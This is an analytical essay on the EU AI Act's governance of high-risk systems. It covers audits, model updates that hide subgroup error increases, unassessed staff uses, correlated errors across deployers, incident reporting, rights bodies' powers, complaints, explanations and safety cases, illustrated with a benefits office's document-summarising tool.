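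Independent audit is the usual remedy for self-checking. An auditor could repeat the provider's tests, try cases the provider avoided and compare the manual with the results. But if the provider chooses and pays the auditor, it can pick a lenient one. Compulsory audits would also need many more qualified auditors, and member states have already been slow to set up the system for the few outside assessments that the Act requires. Finally, without an agreed level of acceptable risk, an auditor can confirm that the provider met its own criteria but not that those criteria were good.

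Under Article 4a, anyone who uses sensitive data to check for bias must not let "other parties" access it. Read literally, this would prevent an outside auditor from seeing claimants' ethnicity. The auditor might get round this by writing the test and having the office run it, but would then have to trust the office to run it correctly.

### When the model changes

A fundamental rights impact assessment describes a system as it was on the day someone signed the assessment, but developers often replace language models. Suppose a model omits a document from 1.1% of files of every kind, and its replacement omits one from 1% of ordinary files and 3% of files with translated letters. If files with translated letters make up 5% of the total, the new overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 3% = 1.1%. The provider can truthfully tell its customers that overall accuracy has not changed, although the risk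 for people with translated letters has nearly tripled.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows how hard this requirement is to apply. In one case, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the explanations that doctors see. Hospital engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations stop being useful, and many clinicians believe they now have a different system. The provider, which has sold licences to 12 healthcare institutions in the country, insists that the system is the same.

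Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same only if it keeps the same function and the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meets those commitments equally well. This is more useful than asking how much code has changed. In the hospital, the new fairness constraints and explanations would make it a different system unless the provider had planned for them. But applied strictly, the test would also count a system as new whenever it improved. A regulator would have to decide how much change to allow for each group, because the 1.1% average would not show the change for people with translated letters.

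Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. If the hospital's engineers made such a modification, the hospital could become a provider without anyone in its legal department knowing.

Providers can also describe future changes in advance, and they must list these changes in the instructions. This is sensible for a planned monthly retraining with fixed tests, but much less so if the description amounts to "we will use newer versions of the model", because nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet.

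The transitional rules may also discourage providers from improving their systems. Older systems stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. EDRi points out that this gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027. They may then avoid redesigning a system, even to fix a fault, because a significant change would bring it under the rules.

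Staged field tests would catch many harmful updates. The office would run the old and new versions on the same files without showing caseworkers the new summaries, then try the new version in one team, and only then switch everyone over. Each stage needs a condition for stopping, such as an omission rate above 1.5% for translated letters. Testing in stages delays the update, which matters if it fixes a security hole, and the developer has to keep the old version available for longer.

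Article 60 of the Act sets rules for tests on real people before a system goes on the market. Providers generally need approval from the national authority and the participants' informed consent, and the system's decisions must be reversible. These are good protections, but people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. A claimant may also doubt that she can safely refuse a request from the office that pays her rent.

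### When staff find a new use

A single employee can start using an AI system for a new purpose without any update from the supplier. Suppose an office buys a general assistant for drafting letters, and a caseworker pastes in a claimant's file and asks whether it looks like fraud. The model may not have changed, but nobody has assessed this use.

Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider of a system if it changes the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This would clearly cover an office that told its staff to check for fraud this way. It is less clear whether the purpose changes when one caseworker does so habitually, or how many caseworkers would have to do it.

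If the office becomes the provider, the assistant's original supplier must normally give it technical documentation, tell it about known faults and allow it access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and most suppliers have good reason to put that in their terms. The office would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out, although it might still be able to demand a written agreement under the separate rule on suppliers.

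The exemption can be defended because a supplier that never tested its assistant for detecting fraud has little useful information about that use, and the office can learn from the warning that it should buy something else. But the caseworker never reads the contract. The 2026 amendment also weakened the duty that might have helped her. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that understanding.

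An office could find such uses by keeping a log of what staff ask and reviewing a sample each month. This would probably work better than a ban, which staff under pressure may ignore. But the log would contain claimants' private information and a detailed record of each caseworker's day, so the office would have to justify interfering with both groups' privacy.

### Many systems, each assessed alone

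Suppose ten public hospitals each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified nurse is one in ten billion. If the hospitals use the same model and it wrongly rejects the same people every time, the chance is 10%, and one qualified nurse in ten cannot get an interview at any of the ten. Each hospital's FRIA would report the same 10% error rate in both cases. Real systems probably fall between these extremes, because hospitals write different job descriptions and add different instructions.

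Buying from different suppliers may not help because, as Marciniak notes, products that look varied can depend on the same infrastructure. The EU database of high-risk systems will not make this shared dependence easy to see, because the provider's entry has no separate item for the general-purpose model inside the product.

Harm can also pass from one system to another. A benefits tool wrongly flags a claimant, the office stops her payment, and she misses a month's rent. Her bank then lowers her credit score, and a housing association's software ranks her below other applicants. The credit score is accurate, since she did miss the rent. The bank and the housing association could each carry out a careful FRIA without learning that the benefits tool's error led to the missed rent.

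Under Article 27, each deployer assesses the effects of its own use, but no article requires anyone to assess the combined effects. The developer of a widely used model could look for errors shared across deployments when it assesses systemic risks, but it can leave discrimination out of that assessment if it thinks the problem is not specific to advanced models.

A regulator could do the work instead. For hiring, it could send the same few hundred invented applications through all ten hospitals' software and count how many qualified candidates every hospital rejects. This would be fairly cheap and would affect no real applicants. Tracing a person from a benefits flag to a lost home would be much harder, because the regulator would have to link records from several organisations, as did SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system that a court stopped. A smaller study with volunteers would intrude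 less, though it might miss the people in most trouble, who have little time to take part.

### Monitoring and reports of serious incidents

After a sale, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor how it performs, partly with information from deployers. The Commission was originally going to set a binding template for the monitoring plan. Under the 2026 amendment, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses apply. The European Parliament and Council wanted to give providers more flexibility, but the change will make it harder for regulators to compare results across providers.

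Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's definition includes deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider and the authority.

Incident reporting works better for injuries than for rights. A hospital knows when a patient has died, but discrimination often appears only when someone compares thousands of cases, and no single wrong flag looks like an incident. The definition of a rights incident also depends on a breach of the law, so the provider has to conclude that its own product contributed to a breach, often before any court has considered the matter, and few companies will volunteer that.

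A better trigger for reporting would be a threshold set in advance. For example, the provider might have to report if a tool wrongly flags one group at more than twice the rate of another over six months. Small offices would sometimes exceed that threshold by chance, so the authority would receive some false alarms, but it would learn of such disparities without waiting for the provider to admit a breach.

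The 2026 amendment also changed who receives some of these reports. The AI Office now supervises the provider when the same company or group of companies develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The exceptions include policing and the courts but not public benefits, so if a model developer sells its own assistant to benefits offices, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the offices.

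Supervision by the AI Office has the advantage that one body can examine both the model's test results and the product, but it can also slow things down. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach has to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Reports of serious incidents also go to the AI Office, which must forward them to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If a claimant in Portugal loses her income and the provider's representative is in Ireland, the AI Office is required to inform the Irish authority but not the Portuguese one.

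### Rights bodies and their staff

Under the European Commission's *Article 77*, equality bodies and similar organisations can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system if the documents do not settle whether someone has broken a law that protects fundamental rights. The authority must involve the body closely, so this power brings a rights assessment and a technical test together. An equality body that suspected the summarising tool could ask for a test with translated letters. The 2026 amendment left this power in place.

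The amendment's effect on access to documents is mixed. EDRi expects that having to go through the market surveillance authority will delay rights bodies and weaken their independence, especially when the system belongs to the police or a migration authority. But under the new text, access is no longer limited to documents about listed high-risk uses. The effect will depend largely on how quickly the authorities answer requests, because the law sets no fixed deadline.

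Not every organisation that works on rights can use Article 77. According to Digital Austria's government page *Artificial Intelligence*, a body qualifies only if national law gives it supervisory or enforcement powers. A human rights institute that only advises the government might not qualify.

It is much harder to establish whether these bodies have enough staff. The Act requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities adequate resources and to report on them every two years, but it contains no such requirement for rights bodies. Two EU directives from 2024 do require adequate resources for equality bodies, without setting staffing levels. Under the amending regulation, the AI Office is also to receive adequate resources, but the EU's budget procedure determines the amount.

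The shortage would probably limit technical testing more than the reading of FRIAs. Suppose an equality body has two people for AI, who together work 440 days a year. If reading a FRIA takes one day, they can read 440 a year. If requesting a technical test takes 40 days, including deciding what to test, they can request 11 and will have no time to read anything else. The body would therefore need good information to choose its cases carefully.

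### Complaints and explanations

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the person to a decision. Data protection law is stronger because someone who complains to a data protection authority can go to court if she hears nothing for three months.

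Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, which the law firm Taylor Wessing summarises as covering the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right will apply when a decision based on a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A claimant whose payments stop should qualify, but one who only receives a letter asking for payslips may not, because the office could say it has not made a decision yet.

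The office can tell the woman that a caseworker read a summary of her file, but it may not know that the model tends to omit translated letters. Marciniak observes that decisions become harder to contest when the data, documentation and expertise are spread over several contracts. Her best chance is probably to ask for the summary and compare it with her file, which would show her that the letter was left out but not why.

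Data protection law may help her more. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides what she may see. But the ruling concerns automated decisions, so an office would probably reply that its caseworker made the decision.

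Fuller publication would help people who do not know what to ask. An office could publish its whole FRIA, with sensitive passages removed, and a yearly table of how many people it flagged, how many flags were wrong, and how long those people waited for their money. A claimant's lawyer could then see that her client's case was one of 400 similar cases. The usual objection, that fraudsters would learn how to avoid the tool, is a reason to keep its indicators secret but not its error rate, because knowing the error rate would not help anyone evade a check. A better objection is that a table by nationality could identify claimants in a town with only four from one country, so some figures would have to cover a whole region.

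### One argument for the whole chain

In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, operators write a safety case, a structured argument that a plant is safe enough to run. The main claim depends on smaller ones, and each of those needs evidence. The same format could include rights. For the summarising tool, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Who is responsible | When the claim lapses |
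|---|---|---|---|
| The office may lawfully use the tool on these files | Statute and legal advice | Office | The law or the data change |
| The tool rarely omits documents, including translated ones | Tests on files like the office's | Provider, with the developer's results | The model changes |
| Caseworkers notice most omissions | A test with documents removed on purpose | Office | Workload rises above an agreed level |
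| Nobody loses rent money while an appeal is pending | Payment and appeal records | Office | Any appeal lasts longer than the agreed limit |

The second and third claims use technical tests, and the first and fourth come from a rights assessment. If the developer replaces the model, the office has to stop relying on the second claim until someone repeats the tests. This approach handles updates better than a form that the office revises when it "considers" that something has changed. It also shows which party has to supply each piece of evidence, so the office can write the second row into its contract before it buys the tool.

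The format cannot be used on its own to determine whether the use is proportionate. Even if all four claims are true, the use could still be disproportionate, because the office could have hired two more caseworkers to read the originals. The argument therefore also needs a claim that no milder measure would work, supported by evidence from an actual comparison.

It also takes a lot of work, which a small office could hardly do for every tool, and a long argument can create false confidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had made many errors and missed the dangers behind the fire, largely because they had assumed that the aircraft was safe. An office that has already paid for its summarising tool will be tempted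 to make the same assumption. It would do well to give the finished argument to a claimants' adviser, with access to some real files and enough paid time to look for false claims.
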